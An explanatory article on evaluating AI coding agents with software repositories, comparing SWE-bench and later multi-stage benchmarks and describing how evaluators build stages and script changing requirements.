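# Using software repositories to evaluate AI agents on long tasks with changing requirements

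## What a repository offers an evaluator

A software repository stores a program's files and the history of changes to them. Researchers use repositories to evaluate AI agents, which are AI models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps to complete a request. The evaluator gives the agent a repository and a request, then tests the code once the agent has finished. To study longer work, the evaluator gives the agent a sequence of requests, called *stages*, for the same program. After every stage, the evaluator runs tests to check whether the new behaviour works and whether the behaviour from earlier stages still works.

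### Commits, pull requests and tests

Most software teams manage their repositories with a version control program called Git. When a developer makes a *commit*, which saves the state of the project, Git records what every file looked like at that moment. According to the introductory guide on Git's website, every copy of a repository carries the project's entire history, so anyone with a copy can restore an old version without contacting a server. Git also computes an identifier from the contents of whatever it stores, so altered contents would no longer match the original identifier.

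On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, a change usually reaches the main version through a *pull request*. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines this as a proposal to merge code from one branch, or parallel line of work, into another. The pull request gathers the discussion, commits, changed lines and results of automated checks in one place. Many pull requests address an *issue*, a ticket in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature.

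A *test suite* is a set of small programs that run parts of the product and compare the outcome with what the developers expect. Teams that practise *continuous integration* merge everyone's work at least daily and run an automated build, including the tests, on each merge. *Continuous Integration* (Fowler, 2024) proposes a demanding standard for the suite, under which commenting out any line or reversing any condition in the product should make some test fail. It also repeats the old caution that tests do not prove the absence of bugs, which applies to everything an evaluator learns from them.

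An agent works with the same equipment. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the company's coding agent as a loop in which the model gathers context, acts and verifies the result. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the suite, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the suite again. The model alone can only produce text. The software around it, called the *harness*, supplies the tools and manages the model's input.

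### SWE-bench

The usual format for evaluating AI on repositories goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, October 2023), which started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The benchmark reused work that developers had already done, since a pull request that resolves an issue comes with a description of the problem and a correct change, and often with tests for that change.

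SWE-bench started with 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and edited test files. The edits to test files became the grading tests, and the remaining edits became the *reference solution*, a known correct change. SWE-bench ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the reference solution, and kept the candidate only if the project installed and ran properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

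The two runs also sort the tests into two groups. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail before the requested change and pass once it is made correctly, so they check whether the request was met. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass before the change and must still pass afterwards, so they catch *regressions*, where a change breaks behaviour that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

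The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the pull request, but not the grading tests, which are therefore called *hidden tests*. To grade an answer, a script restores the old commit, installs the project, adds the test files, applies the model's edits and runs the tests. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure.

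To make the tasks fairer, Jimenez and colleagues dropped issue comments written after work on the pull request had begun, since these could give away the solution. They also excluded tasks whose tests call a function that only the reference solution introduces, because a model would have to guess the function's name. Problems remained even in SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed selection of 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports so many flawed tests and memorised solutions that the company stopped publishing scores on it.

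The best model of October 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search chose the files it read, and it wrote its edits in one go rather than working as an agent. The SWE-bench website credits SWE-agent, a follow-up system by the same group, as the first agent for such work. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026.

Two details of the design matter for longer work. The pass-to-pass tests come only from test files that the original pull request edited, so a model can break something elsewhere in the program and still get full marks. Before the next task from the same project, Git discards the model's changes and restores a version that the developers wrote.

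### Why repositories suit long tasks

An agent's edits persist as files, so an evaluator can hand the same directory back with a new request. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 programming problems of three to eight stages each. Every stage runs in a fresh container, an isolated environment on the computer, and only the working directory carries over. The agent does not get its earlier conversation back, so whatever it worked out at stage 2 can help at stage 5 only if the files reflect it.

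The evaluator can also commit the directory after every stage and return to any commit later, for example to grade it again with better tests or to run stage 5 from two different starting points. This is seldom possible for work outside a repository. Claude Code can undo its edits to files, but according to Anthropic's guide, it cannot restore an earlier state of remote systems such as databases. Restoring code also takes some preparation, because an old version may need the compiler and libraries of its time. Jimenez and colleagues prepared an environment by hand for each release version of their 12 projects, and still had to discard candidates that would not install or run.

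Tests let a computer easily recheck old requirements after each new stage, which would exhaust a human reviewer. For *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 98 stages from the histories of seven open-source projects. Each stage has, on average, 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. They ran the tests three times beforehand and removed those with unstable results, since a test that fails at random would look like a regression.

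Evaluators who use real histories also don't have to invent tasks. Developers wanted these changes and made them, so each change is known to be possible. There are many such histories to draw on. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 100 tasks from 68 repositories, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits between the starting code and the target. But these histories are public, so a model may have been trained on the solutions, a problem known as *contamination*.

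In a real repository's history, later work often depends on earlier work. Deng and colleagues found 109 dependencies among their 98 stages. For example, a new export format might need the data structure that an earlier stage introduced. Because of these dependencies, a mistake at one stage can cause failures at later ones, which would not happen in a set of separate tasks. An evaluator can use the commits to trace such a mistake. If a test passes on the commit after stage 3 and fails on the commit after stage 4, the evaluator can start with the lines that differ between the two. Those lines may not fully explain the failure, since a correct edit at stage 4 can expose a weakness that the agent introduced at stage 1.

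### A fix that passes today

Suppose a calendar program has a function that returns the number of days in February, and it always returns 28. A user reports that 29 February 2024 is missing. An agent could respond in either of these ways:

```python
# Fix A
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year == 2024 else 28

# Fix B
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if calendar.isleap(year) else 28
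```

The fail-to-pass test checks that 2024 gives 29, and the pass-to-pass test checks that 2023 still gives 28. Both fixes pass both tests. The next request is for events that repeat until 2030, and its tests include an event on 29 February 2028. An agent that builds on fix A will fail them unless it notices and repairs the old line. If the evaluator instead starts this second task from the developers' code, which contains the correct leap-year rule, fix A doesn't affect the agent's result on that task.

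A better test at the first stage would have exposed fix A immediately. Poor structure is harder to catch because the program behaves correctly. In one SlopCodeBench problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. Stage 1 covers only Python files, stage 2 adds JavaScript and C++, and stage 5 adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program can meet every requirement at stage 1, but then faces rewrites at stages 2 and 5. If it had put language handling behind one extensible interface, it would only have to add to that interface.

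No test of stage 1 behaviour can distinguish those two programs. Chen and colleagues argue for SWE-CI on the grounds that a brittle fix and a clean one can pass the same test suite, and that the difference appears only when the code has to change. The argument is sound, but it holds only if the later stages include a change that the design decision makes easier or harder. If stage 2 had called for a faster search of Python files, the Python-only design might have caused no difficulty, and the evaluator would have learned nothing about it.

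### Snapshot and continuous evaluation

Chen and colleagues use two functions to express the difference between the two kinds of evaluation. The first, `require`, compares two versions of the code on a chosen set of tests and returns a description of what the first version lacks. The second, `code`, represents the agent's work. It takes the current code and a requirement, and returns new code. Let `c₀` be the starting code and `c*` the target, the version the developers eventually reached.

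In *snapshot evaluation*, each task starts from a fresh, developer-written state of the repository. The requirement depends only on the starting code and the target:

```
r = require(c₀, c*)
```

The agent returns `code(c₀, r)`, the evaluator grades it, and the result goes no further. In *continuous evaluation*, each stage starts from the code the agent itself left at the previous stage:

```
rᵢ   = require(cᵢ, c*)
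cᵢ₊₁ = code(cᵢ, rᵢ)
```

Here the output of one round is the input of the next, so a bad decision in `c₁` remains in `c₂` unless the agent removes it.

The agent's code appears twice in these equations because the requirement also depends on it. In SWE-CI, a model acting as architect studies the failing tests and writes a document with at most five requirements, which a model acting as programmer then implements. This loop runs for up to 20 rounds. Two agents that started with identical code may soon be working on different requirements. The same model normally plays both roles, so the score reflects its skill at both writing requirements and meeting them.

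Orlanski and colleagues fix the requests in advance:

```
yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)
```

In this notation `π` is the agent, `xᵢ` is the specification for stage *i*, and `yᵢ₋₁` is the code left from the stage before, with `y₀` an empty directory. Every agent gets the same specifications in the same order, which makes agents easier to compare. An agent that failed stage 2 still meets stage 3 on schedule. Three stages written out in full give:

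```
y₃ = π(x₃, π(x₂, π(x₁, y₀)))
```

If the evaluator swaps in a reference solution before stage 3, the inner terms disappear and the agent's early decisions no longer affect the final code. A long series of tasks from one repository is therefore not a continuous evaluation if the evaluator resets the code to the developers' version each time.

SWE-Milestone adds a schedule based on dependencies. A planning program releases each stage once the agent has completed that stage's prerequisites, so several stages may be open at once. When the agent submits a stage, the framework copies the code to a separate container and grades it there while the agent keeps working.

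Snapshot evaluation has some advantages over continuous evaluation. Every agent starts each task from identical code, the tasks can run in parallel, and a failure on one doesn't affect the others. In continuous evaluation, a failure at a late stage can mean that the stage was difficult or that the agent was working on code it had already damaged. An evaluator can separate these explanations by running the same stages both ways, as Deng and colleagues did in March 2026. Scores above 80% on the developers' code fell to at most 38.03% on the agents' own code, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest.

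### Businesses, games and websites

Simulated businesses are the main alternative to repositories for studying agents on long tasks. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a vending machine and scored them by final net worth, counting cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 20 machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five agents it evaluated in October 2026 did worse than a rule-based program for managing stock.

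Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Business Arena* that business simulations test something coding benchmarks leave out. They write that even long coding tasks have a correct answer and an environment that doesn't change while the agent works. The agent in their simulated shop faces conflicting evidence about demand, competitors who change their prices, and ongoing running costs. This is a fair criticism of most repository evaluations. Changing the requirements partway through a task addresses part of it, but a repository still has no competitors or customers.

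Profit is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because there is no single correct way to run the shop and nobody knows beforehand what a good result would be. Pan and colleagues wrote their own trading strategies for comparison, and in August 2026 the best of these earned more than twice what the best of 15 models earned on average. The gain or loss from buying stock comes much later and is mixed with the effects of pricing and advertising, so they had to build tools to trace profits back to actions. Runs can also be difficult to repeat. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a trade-off among these simulations. A language model acting as the supplier can haggle, but its replies vary between runs. Simulations built on recorded retail data are easier to reproduce, but they leave out haggling.

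Games have exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can replay them move by move. As with software, the consequences of a mistake may appear later, and a lost position late in a game does not show which earlier move caused it. A game's rules usually stay the same throughout, unlike the requirements of a program in use.

Web tasks are closer to ordinary office work, but the evaluator often has little control over the environment. Sites change, and many routes can lead to an acceptable result. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In WebArena, the checker had rejected acceptable work in 5 of 23 runs. In AssistantBench, which uses the open web, 5 of 23 runs had failed because the task itself was broken, for instance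 because a search engine no longer responded. These samples are small and include no runs marked as successes, so they can't show how often benchmarks pass work that should fail. A language model can replace the fixed checker and accept answers in an unexpected form, but *TimeWarp* (2026) cautions that such a judge costs more and adds random variation to the scores.

Repository tests also sometimes reject correct work, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found. Because the submitted code still exists in full, the evaluator can correct the test and grade the same submission again. This is harder with a live website, which may have changed in the meantime.

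## Choosing where the sequence of changes comes from

An evaluator needs a starting version of a program and an ordered list of changes to request. In a real project's history, the changes come in very different sizes. A commit may correct one spelling mistake, while a *release*, a version that a project publishes for its users, may combine months of work. The evaluator can take a span of commits, use whole releases, or regroup the commits into stages that each serve one purpose. Alternatively, the evaluator can write the whole sequence by hand.

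### Spans of commits

The simplest method is to pick two commits from one repository's history and ask the agent to get from the first to the second. Few such pairs are usable, as the selection for SWE-CI shows. Chen and colleagues searched all Python repositories on GitHub for projects with at least three years of active maintenance and more than 500 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). They also required unit tests, files listing the project's dependencies (the outside libraries it needs), and a permissive licence. These criteria left 4,923 repositories.

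Next, they reduced each history to the main branch and looked for the longest stretches in which the dependencies stayed the same. The first and last commits of each stretch formed a candidate pair. After they dropped pairs with fewer than 1,000 changed lines, 8,311 remained.

The third step was to make the code run. A script built a container for each pair from the later version's configuration files and ran that version's tests in it. If the tests failed to start because a library was missing, the script added the library and tried again. Pairs that failed for any other reason were dropped. This left 1,458 pairs, fewer than one in five.

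Chen and colleagues then ran the later version's tests on the earlier code. They discarded a pair if the tests would not start or if the two versions differed by fewer than five passing tests. Of the 137 remaining pairs, they kept the 100 with the longest time spans and the most commits. These tasks average 233 days and 71 commits between the starting and target versions.

A script can carry out almost all of this procedure, so it is easy to repeat on newer code. The procedure keeps the real start and end points, but the agent does not retrace the 71 commits. The requirements are based on whichever tests still fail, so their order may differ from the order in which the developers worked.

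The rule about dependencies allows both versions to run in one container, but it excludes any period in which the project changed its dependencies, even though adapting to a new version of a library is ordinary maintenance. SWE-Milestone includes a stage in which a Go project moves from version 8 to version 9 of its Redis client library and has to rewrite code for the new interface.

An evaluator could instead replay the commits one at a time. Deng and colleagues argue against this because many commits are trivial while a few contain most of the work. Commit order is also a poor guide to which changes depend on others, since two unrelated changes may have been committed on consecutive days.

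### Whole releases

Maintainers choose when to publish a release and usually describe its contents in release notes, so an evaluator can use releases to mark where a task starts and ends, and the notes as a draft of the request. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) started from the tasks in SWE-bench and a related collection, SWE-Gym, which already had working environments. It kept tasks whose starting commit was exactly a released version and replaced the original issue with the notes for the next release, plus the text of any issues and pull requests linked in those notes. Automatic checks left a few hundred candidates, which manual review reduced to 48 from seven Python projects. The average reference solution edits 21 files and 611 lines, and the average task has 874 tests, 81 of them fail-to-pass.

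In SWE-EVO, the agent receives all the requested changes at once and is judged only on its final code. Le and colleagues did not divide a release into its pull requests because this would guide the agent and make the task more like a series of bug fixes. The agent therefore has to plan the order of work itself. However, each task starts from the developers' code, so SWE-EVO is a snapshot evaluation with very large tasks.

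In results updated in 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 25% of the tasks with each of two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent. GPT-5.2 solved 22.92% with SWE-agent, compared with 72.80% on SWE-bench Verified. Le and colleagues call GPT-5.4 the best model, but their results table contains two higher scores, both with SWE-agent: 39.58% for GLM-4.7 (19 tasks) and 37.50% for GLM-5. With OpenHands, GLM-4.7 scored 4.17% (2 tasks) and GLM-5 scored 8.33%. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness, but a gap this wide could also come from a fault in one set of runs.

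With 48 tasks, each task accounts for about two percentage points of the score, and the 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.4's score runs from 14.9% to 38.8%. About 64% of the tasks were not completed by any combination of model and harness. These tasks had an average of 14.84 linked pull requests, compared with 1.67 for the easiest group. When no agent completes a task, evaluators learn little about which came closest unless they give partial credit.

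*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) divides each release into parts for this reason. Its 115 version upgrades come from 17 repositories in five programming languages, and the median reference solution changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files. The instructions for each upgrade list 3 to 12 targets, each with its own tests. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 met every target in 39.1% of the tasks, and the weakest of 13 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, did so in 5.2%. More complex targets are worth more credit, and Opus 4.7 earned 69% of the available credit on average, so it met some of the targets in many of the tasks it failed.

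Xu and colleagues chose projects with detailed release notes, and experts picked pairs of consecutive versions where the later one added enough new functionality. They removed every later branch and tag from the Git history so that the agent could not look up the answer, and checked that the instructions mentioned every behaviour the tests cover. They then had agents of three ability levels attempt each task, and repaired the tasks where the instructions or tests had caused the failure. They accepted a task only if scores differed distinguishably between the three levels. Because of this selection, the benchmark is useful for ranking models, but its average score no longer estimates how often an agent would succeed at a typical upgrade.

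RoadmapBench also resets the code for each task. *SWE-Chain* (2026) links consecutive releases, so that the agent's version of one release becomes the starting point for the next. It has 155 upgrades from nine Python packages, arranged in 12 chains of 10 to 17 upgrades each. The paper objects that the stages in SWE-CI, SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone do not end where a maintainer shipped a version. This matters to some extent, because maintainers normally get the whole program working before they publish it, so a release is a sensible point at which to run every test. Smaller stages can still be realistic, since developers also work between releases.

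The paper's criticism of SWE-EVO's instructions is more persuasive. Raw issue text can contain terminal output and references to images, and an agent may fail because it misread them. For *SWE-Chain*, GPT-5.4 matched each code edit to an item in the release notes and wrote 1,660 requirements from these matches. In April and May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 60.8% of the tests for the requested upgrades, while the average over nine combinations of model and harness was 44.8%. Agents had one chance per upgrade to repair errors that stopped the tests from running. These are percentages of tests passed, so they are not comparable with RoadmapBench's percentages of completed tasks.

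### Commits regrouped into functional stages

Deng and colleagues wanted stages smaller than a release and more coherent than a single commit, so they built *DeepCommit*, a pipeline in which Claude Opus 4.5 groups the commits between two releases by development goal.

A script first removes commits that touch only documentation, configuration or tests. It then runs `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. If commit 40 edits lines that commit 12 wrote, commit 40 probably depends on commit 12. The model uses these links in four steps:

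1. **Seed commits.** The model picks commits that introduce a new theme and that many later commits build on. It usually finds fewer than 20, and passes over cosmetic edits and quick fixes.
2. **Consolidation.** A separate copy of the model works on each seed, collecting commits that edit the same files, date from the same period or refer to the same issue. Several copies may claim one commit, so a coordinating model assigns every commit to exactly one group.
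3. **Dependency inference.** Where a commit in one group edits lines from another group, the second group becomes a prerequisite of the first. The model also looks for links that `git blame` misses, such as a new function that calls code in a different file.
4. **Splitting and merging.** The model divides very large groups, merges very small ones with their neighbours, and updates the prerequisites.

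SWE-Milestone bases its schedule on the resulting graph of prerequisites, which has no loops. DeepCommit then checks that the stages run. Starting from the older release, it applies the commits in the order the graph requires. When a commit does not fit, the model either adds a missing prerequisite or moves the commit to another group. Each stage gets its own container, in which the code must compile and the tests must load. The three test runs that screen for unstable tests found 0 to 16 per repository. The seven repositories each supply 9 to 23 of the 98 graded stages.

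This method preserves real code and many of the real dependencies, but DeepCommit reorders the commits, so an intermediate version may be one that no developer ever ran. The method also needs more human work than SWE-CI's rules. Experts guided the repair of the environments, and reviewers revised the written requirements for 71% of the stages. The pipeline often fails on periods with more than about 30,000 changed lines. Running one agent through the benchmark costs around $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5.

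Deng and colleagues compared DeepCommit's grouping of commits with a human annotator's for the seven months between versions 1.5.2 and 1.6.0 of scikit-learn. The annotator placed all 373 commits in 14 stages. DeepCommit kept 201 of them, in 12 stages. It dropped 73% of the commits that modernised the build system and 39% of the small, independent bug fixes, so the benchmark underrepresents routine maintenance. On the shared commits, the two groupings agreed moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.538 (1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement). The annotator put 37 stability fixes into one stage because they had the same purpose, while DeepCommit spread them over eight stages according to the code they touched. DeepCommit's grouping is better for studying how one change affects the next, but a project manager would probably recognise the human version more easily.

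A narrower alternative is to follow one feature as it grows. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent first tried splitting a single feature request into stages, but the stages behaved largely like separate tasks. The researchers therefore searched repository histories for successive extensions of the same feature. In their example, stage 1 adds a function that starts a run, stage 2 adds one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and stage 3 lets the feature accept files. They made the starting version by removing the feature's edits from the final code, then restored those edits one stage at a time to create the reference versions. As a result, the code around the feature comes from the end of the period, even at stage 1.

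FeatureArc has 73 such tasks, with 263 stages from 53 repositories. In October 2026, ten agents passed 62.7% of the first stages, but 28.5% of the features worked in full at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on both measures, with 83.6% and 49.3%. Part of the drop between the two measures would occur even if the stages were unrelated, because an agent has more chances to make a mistake in several stages than in one.

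### How large a stage should be

The label "release" does not reliably indicate the size of a change, as the following table shows. The figures are only roughly comparable because some are means and others are medians.

| Benchmark | Unit of work | Size of the reference solution | Starting code for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues | One extension of a feature | 426 lines (median, without tests) | The agent's own |
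| SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues | A group of related commits | 570 lines (mean) | The agent's own |
| SWE-EVO, Le and colleagues | A release | 611 lines (mean) | The developers' |
| *SWE-Chain* | A release | About 690 lines (mean) | The agent's own |
| RoadmapBench, Xu and colleagues | A release | About 3,700 lines (median) | The developers' |

A release in SWE-Chain is closer in size to a stage in SWE-Milestone than to a release in RoadmapBench. Some projects publish small corrections every few weeks, while RoadmapBench selected upgrades with a lot of new code.

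Each stage must be large enough to have at least one fail-to-pass test, or the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent did anything. Some untestable changes are still necessary for later work. Deng and colleagues kept three of these in the sequence without grading them, so that the code and the agent's context would stay complete.

A stage is too large if capable agents fail it even when they start from correct code, because a failure late in a continuous run then isn't evidence of accumulated damage. SWE-Milestone's stages are small enough by this standard, since scores are above 80% when agents start from the developers' code. Larger stages can test whether an agent can divide a long list of changes into a workable plan, which small ones can't. An evaluator interested in planning might therefore choose larger stages, even though they make it harder to find where a run went wrong.

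### Mined and hand-written sequences

Orlanski and colleagues object to all methods that start from an existing project. They argue that an agent working in a human-designed codebase, along a path humans already took, "never pays the cost of its own early design decisions". They set four conditions for a proper evaluation: the agent must build on its own earlier code, the tests must stay hidden, the requirements must describe only the program's external behaviour, and it must be possible to meet them in any programming language.

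In SWE-Milestone, SWE-Chain and FeatureArc, the agent inherits its own bad decisions, but the main structure of the program was in place before the agent started. The repositories in SWE-Milestone contain between 48,000 and 476,000 lines, so an agent that adds a few hundred lines per stage is mostly following someone else's design.

The condition about external behaviour is also hard to meet with mined tests, because developers' tests often call functions by name. SWE-bench dropped tasks in which a model would have had to guess a new name, whereas some later benchmarks reveal the names in advance. FeatureArc's instructions list the names, parameters, constants and error messages that the tests require, and RoadmapBench's instructions specify function signatures and default values. Each detail removes a decision that the agent would otherwise have made. SlopCodeBench avoids this because its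 tests only run the finished program from the command line or send requests to its interface.

Orlanski and colleagues wrote their 36 problems and 196 stages themselves. One author drafted each problem and at least one other reviewed it. They rejected problems that did not really test design decisions or that a leading agent could solve in a single attempt. They then wrote tests and had an agent try every stage to help them find ambiguous requirements. This process takes a lot of expert time and does not scale as well as searching GitHub with a script. Running the benchmark costs about as much as running SWE-Milestone. With the basic prompt, a full run cost $296 for GPT-5.5 and $621 for Claude Opus 4.6.

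Wang and colleagues reply that hand-written stages "do not follow how a feature actually grew in a repository". A person who invents a sequence chooses the surprises and may pick ones that make a neat test. SlopCodeBench's subjects also reflect its authors' interests. Four of its 36 problems are planning tools for the space game EVE Online. Every program starts from an empty directory, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can find its way around a large codebase that other people wrote. Because its authors removed problems that agents found easy, low scores on the rest are partly a result of that selection.

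However, mined sequences are not representative samples of software work either. Chen and colleagues excluded dependency changes, DeepCommit left out almost half of scikit-learn's commits, and all these benchmarks require public projects with good tests. Real developers once wanted the mined changes, which is a point in their favor, but this doesn't show that the changes are typical. Orlanski and colleagues also object to public histories because of the risk of contamination. Their own problems are now on a public website, so that advantage will shrink as new models train on more recent data.

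SlopCodeBench is better for testing whether an agent can design a small program that remains easy to extend, while a mined sequence of changes is better for testing whether an agent can maintain a large program that it did not design.

### Criteria for choosing

After choosing which of these abilities to measure, the evaluator checks whether the stages depend on one another. Shared files are weak evidence of this, because two changes can edit the same file without affecting each other. In FeatureArc, a later stage shares an average of 54.3% of its changed files with earlier stages, and some of that overlap may be incidental. A stricter check is to leave out the reference solution for an early stage and apply the later ones. If the program still builds and the later tests pass, the early stage was not a prerequisite. Deng and colleagues define a "strong dependency" in a similar way.

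Each stage should also be solvable by itself. To check this, the evaluator can give a strong agent the developers' code and the written requirement, then read the failures to see whether the agent or the instructions caused them. Deng and colleagues did this for every stage, then ran trials of the full sequences, which revealed prerequisites they had missed.

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between long sequences and many sequences. SWE-Milestone follows seven projects for up to 23 stages, while FeatureArc covers 53 repositories with an average of 3.6 stages per task. Damage that builds up slowly may not appear within three or four stages. But results within one project are linked, so 98 stages from seven projects provide much less independent evidence than 98 separate tasks would.

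Evaluators should publish how many candidates they rejected at each step and why, as Chen and colleagues did. Without those numbers and reasons, a reader cannot tell that SWE-CI contains no dependency changes, or work out which other kinds of maintenance are missing.

An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by starting from a real repository and writing the later requests by hand. The agent then has to understand a large existing program, and the evaluator can decide when a requirement conflicts with an earlier choice. The repository's history doesn't contain solutions to these new requests, so the evaluator has to write a reference solution and tests for each one.

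## Scripting requirements that change

In a scripted sequence, a user can ask for something, replace it two messages later and never mention the first version again. The evaluator therefore needs to record which requests still apply after each message, because the hidden tests should check only those requests.

Real users reveal their requirements gradually. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examines 34 tasks on which developers worked with a coding agent over several sessions. A task description based only on the developer's first message covered 26% of the requirements, one based on the whole first session covered 54%, and one based on every session covered 75%. The 26% is probably somewhat too low, since even the fullest description missed a quarter of the requirements, but developers clearly had not specified most of the work when it began.

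### A specification as a set of requirements

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, break a specification into *requirement atoms*. An atom is the smallest behaviour that an evaluator can switch on or off and test by itself. It records where the behaviour applies, which input triggers it, what a test should observe, and whether the behaviour is required or forbidden. Each new message then updates the set of atoms in force:

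```
M(t) = (M(t−1) \ D(t)) ∪ A(t)
```

`M(t)` is the set of atoms after message *t*. The evaluator gets it by removing the atoms that the message withdraws, `D(t)`, from the previous set and adding the ones it introduces, `A(t)`. The final specification combines the last `M` with `P`, the obligations that never change.

Most kinds of change fit this rule. Take a program that exports tables:

| Kind of change | Example | Withdrawn | Introduced |
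|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Also export the column names | Nothing | The new atom |
| Replacement | Separate values with semicolons instead of commas | The comma atom | The semicolon atom |
| Narrowing | Only administrators may export | The atom that let everyone export | The atom for administrators |
| Cancellation | Stop logging every export | The logging atom | Nothing |
| Restatement | Remember to use semicolons | Nothing | Nothing |

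Cancelling a requirement does not by itself require the agent to undo the work. After the user withdraws the logging request, no remaining atom requires or forbids a log, so an agent that leaves the logging code in place breaks no rule. If the evaluator wants the logging removed, the user has to say so in the message, and the script needs an atom that forbids logging.

The rule doesn't cover requests that the user postpones or leaves unclear. In *Take It From Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) keep a fuller record of each requirement for their benchmark, ReqMemBench: its settings, its status (active, deferred or removed), its scope, any unresolved questions, and any evidence that the agent has implemented it. Deferring a requirement changes its status but keeps its settings, so a later message can resume it without repeating the settings. When a message is ambiguous, they record an open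 question and keep the last settled version.

Their atoms are also larger than SpecPath's, since one atom can hold several settings. In one project, a client had accepted a calendar dropdown for entering dates in a Word template and later asked for the day/month/year format. The client then asked for ordinary keyboard entry as well:

```
before:  entry = calendar dropdown
         format = day/month/year

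after:   entry = calendar dropdown or keyboard
         format = day/month/year
```

The format carries over even though the last message doesn't mention it. An evaluator who replaced the whole atom with the last message's contents would lose the format.

Scripts can also include a request that conflicts with an earlier one without openly replacing it. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) has such conflicts among its 26 tasks, which run for 5 to 15 rounds each. Of the 13 agents it evaluated, the weaker ones usually missed early requirements, while the stronger ones had trouble with conflicts, self-correction and regressions in later rounds. The evaluator has to decide in advance which of two conflicting requests takes precedence, and the messages must give the agent enough information to reach the same decision.

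### Different histories, same final requirements

One SpecPath task comes from a pull request to Tracecat, an open-source project. It concerns secrets, which are stored credentials such as passwords. Under the final rules, looking up a missing required secret must raise a `SecretNotFoundError`. Looking up a missing optional secret must return a default value if the caller supplied one, and otherwise `None`.

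The evaluator can state both rules at once, or can first ask for the older behaviour and then replace it:

```
Direct:    M(1) = {required, optional}

Override:  M(1) = {old}
           M(2) = ({old} \ {old}) ∪ {required, optional}
                = {required, optional}
```

Both histories end with the same set of requirements. In the override history, the old rule is still visible, so the agent has to recognise that it no longer applies. In one run, an agent that had succeeded on the direct request kept the old behaviour after the override history and failed the test for a missing required secret.

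SpecPath also has split histories, in which one message introduces some of the final rules and a later message adds the rest. The earlier rules still apply even though the last message doesn't repeat them, so an agent can't succeed by always following only the latest message.

Wu and colleagues write the messages in ordinary language, without labels that mark a rule as new or withdrawn. A program can confirm that the hidden record leads to the right final set of requirements, but not that the messages match the record. Two reviewers therefore read the messages without the record and listed the requirements in force. Four histories were ambiguous because they repeated only some of the rules, which could imply that the others had lapsed. After revisions, both reviewers recovered the correct set from all 25 main histories. Any evaluator who scripts changes should do a check like this, since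 an agent that misreads an ambiguous message has not necessarily made a mistake.

SpecPath has five tasks, each from a different Python project. Wu and colleagues combined seven models with two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, to make 14 agent configurations. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.4-Mini, Grok-4.20-Nonreasoning, Kimi-K2.7-Code, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Max. Each configuration attempted every history three times. Each run started from a fresh copy of the repository, and the agent saw the complete history before it wrote any code. The repository, tests and time limit stayed the same, so only the messages differed between histories.

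In results from August 2026, agents' average success rates were nearly equal, at 78.8% of runs with the direct request and 78.7% with the four equivalent histories. Wu and colleagues then grouped the runs into blocks, each containing one configuration's attempts at one task with the direct request and all four equivalent histories. The agent succeeded on the direct request in 100 complete blocks, but in 35 of those it failed on at least one of the equivalent histories.

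| History | Average success | Failures in the 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: states the final rules once | 78.8% | None, by selection |
| Duplicate: states them, then repeats them | 75.8% | 19 |
| Split: introduces them over several messages | 77.7% | 11 |
| Override: states an old rule, then replaces it | 81.1% | 8 |
| Cancellation: adds a temporary rule, then withdraws it | 80.3% | 13 |

The 35 blocks are weaker evidence than they appear, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time on the same request. If every run had an independent 78.7% chance of success, about 62% of blocks would include at least one failure in the four extra attempts. The observed share is lower, presumably because some configurations nearly always succeed on some tasks. Plain repetition, which changes nothing, also caused the most failures, and replacing a rule caused the fewest. To separate the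 effect of the history from chance, an evaluator would need to run the direct request four more times in each block and count the failures.

Wu and colleagues note that runs vary at random, and they don't attribute the failures to revised requirements or to any particular mechanism in the models. Adding neutral messages lowered average success by 4.0 percentage points and rewording the request lowered it by 3.1, but both confidence intervals include zero. The study used only five selected tasks, so it can't show how common such failures are in software work. In addition, 276 of the 1,470 planned runs were lost to faults in model services, records or tests, and only 127 of 210 blocks had a scored run for all five histories.

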